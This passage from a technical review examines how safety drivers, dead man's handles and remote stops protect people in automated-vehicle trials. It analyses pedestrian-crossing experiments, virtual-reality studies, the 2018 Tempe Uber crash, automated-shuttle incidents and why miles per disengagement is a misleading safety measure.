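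The handle had advantages over a brake pedal. If the experimenter on board fainted or fell out, the vehicle would lose power and stop. The experimenter could also stop it deliberately by letting go, which is quicker than moving a foot to a pedal. The cut-off was in the firmware, the low-level software that controls the motors, so it did not depend on the navigation program.

A dead man's handle cannot detect inattention, however. A daydreaming person can keep holding it down, and a startled one may grip it harder. The Lincoln experimenter also had other work to do, including counting down to each crossing and adjusting the vehicle's starting position. "Fully mitigated" therefore overstates what the handle did. The speed cap of 0.2 metres per second did more to protect participants, because it made a late release unlikely to hurt anyone. A car at 30 km/h is about 42 times as fast and has more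 than 1,700 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram, so it would roll on after the power was cut unless the handle also applied the brakes.

The researchers also slowed the pedestrians to less than a third of normal walking speed by having them place one foot on each floor tile. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had gone first, and further away if the vehicle had, to produce as many close contests as possible. The three emergency stops in 540 crossings are therefore not an estimate of how often people would force a stop on an ordinary path.

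### People who test the safeguard

The penalty for being stopped did little to deter the participants in the three emergency stops, who said they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the handle. The printed instructions had told everyone that a "human safety passenger" would abort the crossing if they were at risk, and that they would then count as "dead" and the crossing as failed. This penalty was as close as the researchers could safely come to the consequences of a real collision.

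The model helps to explain why. In a simplified game with only one turn, suppose that slowing down costs the pedestrian one second and a collision costs *C* seconds. If the vehicle keeps going with probability *q*, walking on costs the pedestrian *qC* seconds on average. It is then worth walking on whenever:

*q* < 1/*C*

If the pedestrian would lose 100 seconds in a collision, they should walk on only if there is less than a 1% chance that the vehicle will keep going. If they would lose three seconds, a chance of up to 33% is acceptable.

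Soni and Fox programmed the vehicle with a penalty of 100 seconds, based on earlier experiments, but found that three seconds best fitted their participants' behaviour. Trust in the operator could account for a difference of this size. If a person believes that the operator will prevent 97 out of 100 collisions, the expected penalty falls from 100 seconds to three.

Soni and Fox raise two other possible explanations for the low figure. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second is not very frightening, regardless of who is holding the handle. The model also counts an uncomfortably close encounter as a collision, and people would place less value on avoiding one of those than on avoiding an actual collision. Crossings without an operator could settle the question, but Soni and Fox ran none. The three participants' own accounts are the most direct evidence that the handle mattered, although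 people who have just forced an emergency stop may prefer to say it was deliberate.

If the accounts are accurate, some or all of the three encounters would not have happened without the handle, so the three stops cannot be counted as three accidents prevented. A safeguard that encourages risky behaviour has to work well enough to make up for the extra risk. Suppose that, without the handle, people would have forced a dangerous encounter once in 1,000 crossings instead of once in 180. The operator would then have to stop the vehicle in time in at least 82% of encounters to keep the number of collisions from rising. Three successful stops do not establish that rate, since they are also consistent with an operator who misses more than half.

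Researchers could discourage participants from testing the safeguard by hiding it or playing it down, as the Alcalá team did. Soni and Fox chose not to deceive their participants, who therefore gave better-informed consent. This openness was safe because their vehicle was slow enough to be harmless. If a participant had tested the driver by stepping out a few metres in front of a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h, the driver could not have reacted in time.

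### Stops held outside the vehicle

Researchers can use a really empty vehicle if the emergency stop is outside it. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Japan cross in front of an automated car while a controller stood at the roadside with a wireless stop button. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) used a small remotely controlled robot at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria. In the Carlos III study, the person who could stop the vehicle was off site.

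| Trial | Encounters | Speed | Who could stop the vehicle | What pedestrians knew | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izquierdo and colleagues | 160 passes | 30 km/h before braking | Safety driver and rear-seat supervisor | Driver would act only against imminent damage | None by the driver |
| Soni and Fox | 540 crossings | Up to 0.2 m/s | Experimenter on board with a dead man's handle | Experimenter would abort if they were at risk | 3 |
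| Gui and colleagues | 120 recorded crossings | Up to 20 km/h | Roadside controller with a wireless button | A remote stop was in place | None |
| Del Re and colleagues | 224 interactions | Not stated | Remote operator | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* | 135 pedestrians | Not stated | Remote operator off site | Not told about the data collection | Not stated |

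The Japanese study took place in a reserved area marked with cones. Each participant started 3.2 metres from the road, where they could not see the car until they took a step forward. In half the trials the car stopped about 3 metres before the crossing point, and in the other half it drove on. In some trials, a light strip or animated eyes indicated whether the car would yield. Participants had to judge when it was safe and then actually cross.

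The trials in which the car drove on were the hardest to supervise. When a car is supposed to stop, a controller can watch for a failure to slow down, but here the only warning would have been a pedestrian stepping out. At 20 km/h, a car travels 8.3 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time and needs another 2.2 metres for emergency braking. If someone had stepped out less than about 10.5 metres ahead, the controller could not have stopped the car in time. A 0.3-second delay in the wireless link would have added 1.7 metres. The car had a laser scanner for detecting its surroundings, but Gui and colleagues do not say whether it would have braked for a person.

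Such a mistake was possible because some participants misunderstood the displays. Eighteen of the 20 thought the eyes showed that the car had noticed them, but two thought the eyes showed where it was about to go. Three were unsure whether a green light was meant for them or for the car, and strong sunlight sometimes made the light strip hard to see. The controller operated the displays and managed the car as well as monitoring safety. Divided attention of this kind made people miss failures in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment.

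Nobody crossed unsafely, and the controller never needed to press the button. These participants, like those at Lincoln, knew that someone could stop the vehicle, but there is no sign that they tested this. The car could travel almost 28 times as fast as the Lincoln vehicle, so a slow response by the controller could have injured them. They had also been asked to behave naturally, whereas the Lincoln participants were competing with the vehicle to go first. On five-point scales, they rated the trial's similarity to real life at 3.10 on average and how genuine their own behaviour was at 3.95.

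At Linz, Del Re and colleagues deliberately removed some of the caution that had protected the Alcalá volunteers. To imitate distracted pedestrians near a tram, they had ten participants walk back and forth across a small robot's fixed route while answering trivia questions on a phone, with music playing through headphones for half of the crossings. They used the robot because a car would have raised serious safety concerns. Their paper describes no emergency stop apart from the remote operator's ordinary control.

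The operator's task was closer to driving than to supervising, since there was no automated system to take over from. It may still have been difficult, because distracted people rarely gave way. Without a warning from the robot or the phone, participants waited for the robot to pass in only 3% of interactions, compared with 18% with one.

This study has a better measure of danger than the number of collisions. For each person who crossed in front of the robot, the researchers calculated the post-encroachment time, the interval between the person leaving the robot's path and the robot reaching the same point. Every crossing provides a measurement, even when nobody is hurt, so researchers can see whether people regularly escape by half a second or by three seconds. The interval averaged 2.97 seconds without a warning and 3.41 seconds with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.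 Warnings produced a clearer improvement for participants wearing headphones.

The researchers excluded three interactions in which pedestrians and other obstacles forced the robot to stop. As with the discarded Alcalá data, the exclusion makes sense for studying normal crossings, but a safety review should begin with those three interactions.

The people at the Carlos III campus did not know they were in a study, so they had the least reason to behave like participants. As the vehicle drove along its 30-metre route, a screen showed a green or red sign, open or closed eyes, or nothing. Closed eyes meant the vehicle had not detected the pedestrian. Of the 23 people who saw the closed eyes, 21 kept walking, as did 25 of the 26 who saw a red sign. Another 43 people did not look at the vehicle.

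*Response of Vulnerable Road Users* gives no speed for the vehicle, but the average distances and times to collision suggest that it was moving at about walking pace. The low speed probably explains people's confidence. It also casts some doubt on how much of the boldness at Lincoln was due to the handle, since the Carlos III pedestrians walked in front of a slow vehicle without knowing that anyone could stop it.

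The low speed also made the remote stop more plausible as a safeguard. Most people who crossed in front did so when the vehicle was 5 to 9 metres away, and at 1.5 metres per second it would take more than three seconds to travel 5 metres. But *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* does not report what the operator could see from off site, how long a stop command took to arrive, or whether anyone tested the remote stop. An operator who depends on a camera and a radio link could lose the view and the ability to stop the vehicle at the same moment.

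### Crossing in virtual reality

In virtual reality, the car poses no physical danger, so a researcher can make it drive straight at a participant. Earlier versions of the Sequential Chicken experiment used virtual reality for this reason and allowed collisions. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest using it to include children, whom they could not ask to walk in front of a real test car. Its usefulness depends on whether people behave in a headset as they would in the street.

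Martín Serrano and colleagues compared real and virtual crossings. They built a virtual copy of a real crosswalk at Alcalá, including the car, its braking profiles and its light strip. The 18 participants wore a headset and motion sensors and walked across an area 8 metres long and 3 metres wide. They made the same four crossings in reality and in virtual reality, with gentle or harder braking and with the light strip on or off.

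Participants were more cautious in virtual reality, even though the car could not hurt them. With the light strip off, they waited longer before deciding to cross, letting the virtual car come closer. They felt less safe than at the real crosswalk, most clearly when the car braked gently. They walked slightly more slowly and spent much more time looking at the car while crossing. With the light strip on, the differences in distance and felt safety were too small to establish.

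The virtual crossings also exaggerated the effect of the light. When the car braked hard, a green light led people to cross earlier in virtual reality but not in the street. At the real crosswalk, participants gave more weight to how the car was moving. A company that tested its display only in a headset could therefore overestimate how much the light would influence pedestrians when a real car brakes hard.

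The equipment may explain part of the gap. The headset showed only 15 to 20 frames per second, which makes movement less smooth and could make a car's speed harder to judge. Half of the participants had never used virtual reality, and another third had tried it only once. The researchers think people also looked at the virtual car out of curiosity. More practice and a faster computer might narrow the gap, but the study cannot show by how much. The study also covered only one car at one crosswalk on a sunny day.

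Its statistics also make the overall result look more certain than it is. Martín Serrano and colleagues used Fisher's method to combine their measures of distance, waiting time, felt safety and perceived aggressiveness, and reported more than 99% certainty that people were more cautious in virtual reality when the light strip was off. Fisher's method assumes the tests it combines are independent, but these measures came from the same 18 people making the same crossings, and someone who waits longer will let a braking car come closer. The difference in distance is convincing by itself, but the combined figure overstates how much evidence the other measures add.

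The real crossings also had a driver in the car and a supervisor with an emergency stop, and participants could reasonably assume that a university would not let a car hit them. They may have seemed more cautious in virtual reality partly because these protections made them bolder than usual at the real crosswalk. The study therefore measures how behavior in virtual reality differs from behavior in a protected trial, which may not match how it differs from behavior on an ordinary street.

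Virtual reality is most useful for comparing pedestrians' responses to failures that no ethics committee would allow on a road, such as a car that shows a green light but does not brake. It provides no evidence about whether a safety driver would have stopped that car, because the simulation does not include one.

Gui and colleagues tried replacing the pedestrians with GPT-4.1, an AI model that can interpret images as well as text. They gave it a profile of each of their 20 participants, showed it video of the approaching car one second at a time, and asked whether it would walk on or stop. The simulated pedestrians started to cross after 5.25 seconds on average, compared with 5.07 seconds for the real ones, but their times varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.72 seconds, compared with 1.67). Newer models may come closer, but a simulation that reproduces the average and misses the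 extremes leaves out the people most likely to need an emergency stop. Gui and colleagues recommend using the simulation to find flaws in a procedure before a trial, but advise against relying on it to predict extreme behaviour.

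## Crash investigations: Tempe and the low-speed shuttles

The volunteer trials produced too few emergencies to show much about how supervision fails. Crashes provide better evidence, because a test vehicle usually records its speed and what its software detected, and sometimes where its safety driver was looking. The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental software hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

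### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, with a safety driver alone on board. The road was dry, had street lighting and a 45 mph speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The NTSB combined the car's data with video from a camera facing the driver:

| Time before impact | Speed | Automated system | Safety driver |
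|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down, since about 6 s |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 44.8 mph | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Classifies her as a bicycle, first staying still, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
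| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins, with no alert | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | Disengages | Starts steering left |
| 0.7 s after impact | 37 mph | Off | Brakes |

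The car lost a little speed in the last 1.5 seconds because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no history of moving sideways. Uber's engineers had programmed the software to predict that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay put. They had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

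When the software finally placed Herzberg in the car's path, it did not brake. The engineers had built in a one-second delay for emergencies because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over. They defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

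The one-second delay was probably not decisive by itself. Within its limits, the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and it had only 1.2. Braking at once would have slowed the car by about 8 mph, to roughly 35 mph when it hit Herzberg, instead of the actual 39. The car was about 22 metres away, roughly the distance in which the Volvo's brakes could have stopped it if they had reached full force immediately, but Uber had reserved braking that hard for the safety driver.

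### Where the safety driver was looking

The safety driver had put a phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting out. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

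Records from the streaming service indicate that a television show was playing on her account throughout the trip. She and her lawyers gave different explanations of what she was doing, but in both she was not watching the road. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged unusual events, but the tablet had recorded no input from her near the time of the crash. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

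The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation is plausible, given the experiments on complacency and the 73 times she had completed the route in automated mode. But the evidence in her case is indirect, because nobody had measured how much she trusted the car, and a person who sets up a phone before the drive begins may simply find the work dull. In either case, Uber needed a way to notice that a driver had stopped watching.

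### Protections that Uber removed or did not use

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could respond to pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

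Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Sometimes slowing down was enough, because it gave her time to walk clear. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors. The test car was also travelling at the top of the system's speed range for pedestrian braking, which went up to 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard Volvo also either avoided the collision or slowed significantly before it.

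In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That would have left the safety driver about 1.3 seconds to start braking hard enough to stop, well below the 2.25-second average that Zhang and colleagues found for urgent takeovers. The automatic braking would therefore have helped more than the warning. By December 2018, Uber's engineers had made their system compatible with Volvo's by moving their radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. They could have done this before putting the car on public roads.

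Until autumn 2017, Uber's cars also carried a second person in the front passenger seat, who followed the car's path on a laptop and recorded unusual events. Uber then introduced a tablet simple enough for the safety driver to do both jobs, and used the change to put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a layer of protection and gave the safety driver more to do, including occasional reasons to look away from the road. It is hard to know whether someone working on a laptop would have noticed Herzberg, but a colleague's presence might have discouraged the driver from watching television.

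Uber could have discovered the problem from its own recordings. Its cars had a camera facing the driver, but managers rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Finding so many violations in so few checks should have prompted Uber to review more video. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched the Tempe driver's video before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

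### What an attentive driver could have done

The car's forward-facing video makes the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg emerges from the darkness only about two seconds before impact, so the crash looks unavoidable. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car along the road at night, and from 194 metres away the officer at the wheel could see a colleague in dark clothes holding a bicycle. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so 194 metres overstates the distance at which a safety driver would have noticed Herzberg. But investigators established that nothing had blocked the view of her during the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

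When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away and Herzberg was just entering the next lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver who applied maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped before reaching her.

This figure appears to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. That is too cautious, because a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at constant speed. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and police found that it could brake at 9 m/s² on that road. The time available to start braking was therefore:

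(74 − 20² / (2 × 9)) / 20 ≈ 2.6 seconds

A driver would have spent some of that time realising that the car was not going to slow down. If the driver expected comfortable braking of 3 m/s², the car would have had to start braking about 67 metres from Herzberg, 0.4 seconds after the road straightened. Recognising the failure once the car was going 6 km/h faster than expected would have taken another 0.6 seconds, leaving about 1.7 seconds to decide and brake. An alert driver with a foot hovering over the pedal, as Uber required, could probably have managed it. With a total delay of 3.0 seconds instead of 2.6, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph.

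Uber's instructions made a timely response less likely. The company expected drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. A driver who followed this strictly could have let much of the 1.7 seconds pass. Even a driver who was watching Herzberg might have waited too long, as some drivers did in Victor and colleagues' experiments. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The calculation supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that an attentive driver would certainly have had time.

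When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The most valuable change may have been a new maximum speed of 25 mph. At that speed, a driver who first saw Herzberg from 74 metres away would have had about 6 seconds to start emergency braking.

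### Causes and legal outcomes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to the company's poor safety culture. Uber's automated-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The investigators thought the high level of methamphetamine in her blood might have affected that decision.

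The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and only the driver faced consequences in the criminal courts. Sheila Polk (2019), the county attorney of Yavapai County, reviewed the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter that does not explain her reasoning, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She also thought the video probably misrepresented the events, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

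Maricopa County then charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as LAist reports. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

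Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019). Its decisions to disable the Volvo's automatic braking, remove the second person and leave the video unwatched had left Herzberg's safety dependent on one person's attention. Because Uber settled and faced no charges, a jury never had to decide whether those decisions were reasonable.

### Las Vegas: the wrong control within reach

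Automated shuttles ought to be easier to supervise than a car at 44 mph, because they follow short fixed routes at low speed and early trials put a trained attendant on board. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) describes a collision in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017 between a shuttle made by the French company Navya and a truck reversing into an alley. It was the shuttle's first day carrying the public in the city.

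The shuttle detected the truck from 45 metres away, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres short, as its makers intended. The attendant had also seen the truck, and just before the shuttle came to rest he pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The truck kept reversing. The attendant and the seven passengers waved at its driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it, but nobody was hurt.

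Eleven seconds is about four times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review. The attendant noticed the danger and had time to respond, but he had no suitable control within reach. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the hand-held controller he needed to reverse it or sound the horn was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. The button he could reach could not stop a truck from hitting a stationary shuttle, and it switched off the motor he needed to back away.

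The shuttle's attendant told investigators that he had thought about switching to manual control but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also the policy of his employer, Keolis. Yet when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told federal regulators that trained drivers would be in a position to take control if needed. The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the truck driver, who had seen the shuttle and expected it to stop further away. It named the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing cause. Afterwards, Keolis required attendants to take the controller out of storage at the start of every trip.

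### Columbus: harm from an emergency stop

Stopping can itself cause an injury. On 20 February 2020, a shuttle made by EasyMile, another French company, was travelling at 7.1 mph through a residential part of Columbus, Ohio, when it braked suddenly. One of its two passengers slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, according to *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024), an account by Smart Columbus, the city body that ran the service. The software stopped the shuttle whenever the vehicle's condition departed from a set of safety rules.

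The trigger was inside the vehicle, so the operator on board could not have anticipated it by watching the road. A quicker reaction would not have helped either, because a shuttle braking at 5 m/s² from 7.1 mph stops in about 0.6 seconds, and once braking has started, an emergency stop button can only make the shuttle brake harder. A seat belt protects the passenger without anyone having to react.

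The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020). EasyMile defended the sudden stop as "the safest response" (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2020) but agreed to fit seat belts, play a recorded warning about sudden stops, give operators more training and provide an alternative manual remote control. It also loosened some of the software's rules, within set safety limits. Smart Columbus (2020) acknowledged that such adjustments would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them.

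Uber's engineers had delayed emergency braking to avoid this kind of false alarm. This put people outside the car at greater risk, while EasyMile's choice put the risk on its passengers. EasyMile's choice seems much better at shuttle speeds and with seat belts.

### Tokyo: both brakes, too late

On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, a small automated bus, hit Aramitsu Kitazono in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics. Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, was walking across a pedestrian crossing as the bus turned right. According to a Toyota statement in Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021), the bus detected him and braked automatically, and the operator also applied the emergency brake, but the bus made contact with him before it stopped. Kitazono suffered cuts and bruises and had to withdraw from his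 event.

Reuters' *Toyota halts all self-driving e-Palettes after Olympic village accident* (2021) reported that the bus was moving at only about 1 to 2 km/h and that the operator was using a joystick. During a 1.5-second reaction time, a vehicle moving at 2 km/h travels about 80 centimetres, while a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.1 metres. Most of the closing speed may therefore have come from Kitazono, who could not be expected to see the bus and stop. A low speed protects people from serious injury, but it cannot prevent contact if they walk into a vehicle's path at the last moment.

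Toyota said in a statement, quoted in Carmudi's *Toyota e-Palette resumes operation after pedestrian collision in Olympic Village*, that the operator had "confirmed conditions were safe" beforehand. The decisive mistake was probably that judgement rather than a slow response once Kitazono was in the way. Because the operator was using the joystick, the collision is weak evidence about people supervising automation. It more closely resembles an ordinary driver's misjudgement, with automatic braking as a backup that came on too late.

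Toyota (2021) concluded that safety in the village depended on pedestrians, vehicles and infrastructure together, including the staff who guided people at crossings. When the service resumed, the buses had extra staff and gave their operators more control, according to the BBC's *Tokyo 2020*. Extra staff beside the road could stop a pedestrian before the operator has to react. Giving the operator more control is a less obvious remedy, because the operator was already using the controls when the collision happened.

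### When the takeover goes wrong

Trials on Japanese roads have produced several minor collisions in which a trained person was watching and either did not intervene or intervened badly. A list compiled at Nagoya University (2022) includes a 2019 collision in Oita, where a Gunma University bus lost satellite positioning and turned left too close to the kerb. The driver did not correct the steering because he or she thought the bus would get round, and the rear wheel hit the kerb. This driver made the same mistake in a road trial that participants in Victor and colleagues' experiments made on a test track.

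In Otsu in 2020, a driver took over the steering and brakes during a U-turn but misjudged the width of the bus and hit a fence post. The list also attributes the collision to the choice of route, which included a place that needed great care even under manual control. In Hitachi that December, a bus swerved suddenly into a guardrail because someone had forgotten to restart the equipment that estimated its position. A check before departure would have been more reliable protection than the driver's reflexes.

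A safety driver's takeover can cancel an automatic response that would have worked. In March 2020, a Navya shuttle was pulling in towards a stop in the Marunouchi district of Tokyo when it approached a parked car. It started to slow, briefly lost track of the car and sped up again. The operator applied a weak manual brake. According to an account published by Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, the shuttle then detected the car again and commanded strong automatic braking, but the manual command overrode it. About half a second later, the operator switched to strong manual braking, and the shuttle hit the parked car while slowing down.

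Navya examined the data, ran simulations and tested the vehicle. It concluded that the shuttle would have missed the car if the operator had either left the braking to the software or pressed the emergency stop at once. Navya had an interest in clearing its vehicle, but the shuttle's operating company did its own checks and also identified the operator's intervention as the direct cause. The company said the operator had intervened because of the unstable detection.

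The operator had good reason to act, since the shuttle was speeding up towards an obstacle, but the design made a reasonable, moderate response worse than doing nothing. Engineers could avoid this by having the vehicle apply whichever braking command is stronger. They would also have to train operators to go straight to full braking, which would cause more falls like the one in Columbus.

On 15 November 2021, a remote operator was in charge of a vehicle in Ito during an official road test before a planned trial. The driver's seat was empty, and a safety attendant sat beside it. Shizuoka Prefecture's *歩行者との接触事案の原因究明及び再発防止対策について*, an inquiry into the incident and how to prevent another, reports that the radio signal deteriorated and the operator's picture broke up as the vehicle went downhill. The operator pressed the brake, but the vehicle did not respond. The attendant, the only person still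 able to brake, noticed and slowed the vehicle just before its left mirror touched a pedestrian. The pedestrian was unhurt, and the organisers cancelled the trial.

MLIT's *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a casebook for local groups planning trials, describes similar mistakes. It includes two types of collision caused by errors in switching between automated and manual driving. In one the driver was looking away, and in the other the driver trusted the system too much. In another case, a passenger fell when a vehicle accelerated suddenly. The ministry reconstructed its examples from real incidents, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what happened in any one incident.

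### What a single crash can establish

One well-documented crash is enough to prove that a protection can fail, and often to explain how. The Las Vegas collision showed that an attendant could not use a controller kept in a closed compartment, and that was reason enough for Keolis to take it out. The Marunouchi case revealed a conflict between two braking commands that engineers could reproduce and correct.

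Investigators can learn much less from a crash about how often a protection fails. Uber's safety driver had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same road earlier that evening without incident. If the driver had braked for Herzberg in time, Uber would have recorded one more intervention and the NTSB would have had nothing to investigate. Because investigators study the cases that ended in crashes, they cannot tell from those alone what share of the system's errors safety drivers correct.

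Even over the whole fleet's mileage, one death would be compatible with a very wide range of risks. A rate for the Tempe route alone is also misleading, because it singles out the route where someone died and leaves out Uber's other routes and cities. The company's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, and one death over that distance gives a rate per mile more than 160 times the national rate that RAND cites.

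The Tempe crash is a good reason to think that a second person in the car could prevent a death, but a company deciding whether that protection is worth the expense also needs to know how many errors two people miss compared with one. That requires records of trips on which someone intervened successfully or nobody needed to.

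## What fleet records show about interventions and crashes

Companies that test in ordinary traffic record far more interventions than crashes. They call each switch from automated to manual control a disengagement, whether the safety driver or the system starts it. The number of miles driven per disengagement doesn't measure the safety of the car or the skill of its safety driver, though outsiders have often used it to rank companies.

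### Why miles per disengagement mislead

The best-known records are the disengagement reports that companies testing in California have filed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. A typical entry gives the date, the type of road, whether the driver or the system ended automated driving, and a brief description of the cause. The company also reports its test mileage.

A company's total number of disengagements, or exits from automated mode, depends on which ones it counts. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), who worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, include every exit in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, and point out that some California regulations cover only certain safety-relevant ones. Only a tiny fraction of Waymo's disengagements were related to safety, and in simulation more than 99.9% would not have led to any contact if the driver had not taken over.

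In the 6.1 million miles that Waymo's data cover, 29 disengagements would have led to a contact if the driver had not taken over. These were at most one in a thousand of all disengagements, so Waymo's drivers must have disengaged at least 29,000 times, or once every 210 miles. The company estimated that its drivers prevented a contact only once every 226,000 miles, so using the disengagement rate as the car's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about a thousand.

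The total also depends on how readily the driver intervenes, and a driver who slept through the test would record no interventions. In the signal detection example, the driver becomes more reluctant to intervene. If one in every 1,000 approaches to a crosswalk is dangerous, that driver's disengagements fall from about 1,008 to 207 in every 10,000 approaches, while missed dangers rise from one to three. The company could report that disengagements had fallen by four-fifths, although its software had not changed.

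Even the driver may not know whether a takeover was necessary. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) describes Tesla owners who took over because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust the system. One owner said of a turn, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

### Replaying a takeover

Companies try to settle such cases by counterfactual simulation. They replay the recorded scene on a computer and estimate what would have happened without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues did this for Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona, in four steps:

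1. The simulated car starts with the real car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of takeover. The software version that was running that day receives the recorded sensor data and drives on for a few seconds.
2. The analysts compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone nearby. If the paths never overlap, they count no contact.
3. If the paths do overlap, a model replaces the other road user's recorded path with a predicted response, such as braking after a certain reaction time.
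4. If the two still touch, the analysts estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. For example, a Waymo slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. Its safety driver can see that the pedestrian is not going to cross, so he or she takes over and speeds up. In the replay, the software keeps slowing. The vehicle behind had no reason to brake in real life, so its recorded path runs through the simulated Waymo, although a real motorist would probably have slowed down too.

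Waymo's model simulates only one response to each situation, so it misses some of the risk. If four in five motorists would have braked in time, the model may show no collision, but 100 such situations would produce about 20. Schwall and colleagues suggest that future simulations could estimate probabilities instead.

The order of the steps is another weakness, because the behaviour model runs only when the recorded paths overlap. It can rule out a suspected collision but cannot find one that the second step missed. For example, a safety driver might take over and sound the horn, causing a cyclist to stop. In the replay, the cyclist still stops without the horn, and the car passes safely. The analysts would count a takeover that prevented an injury as one that made no difference.

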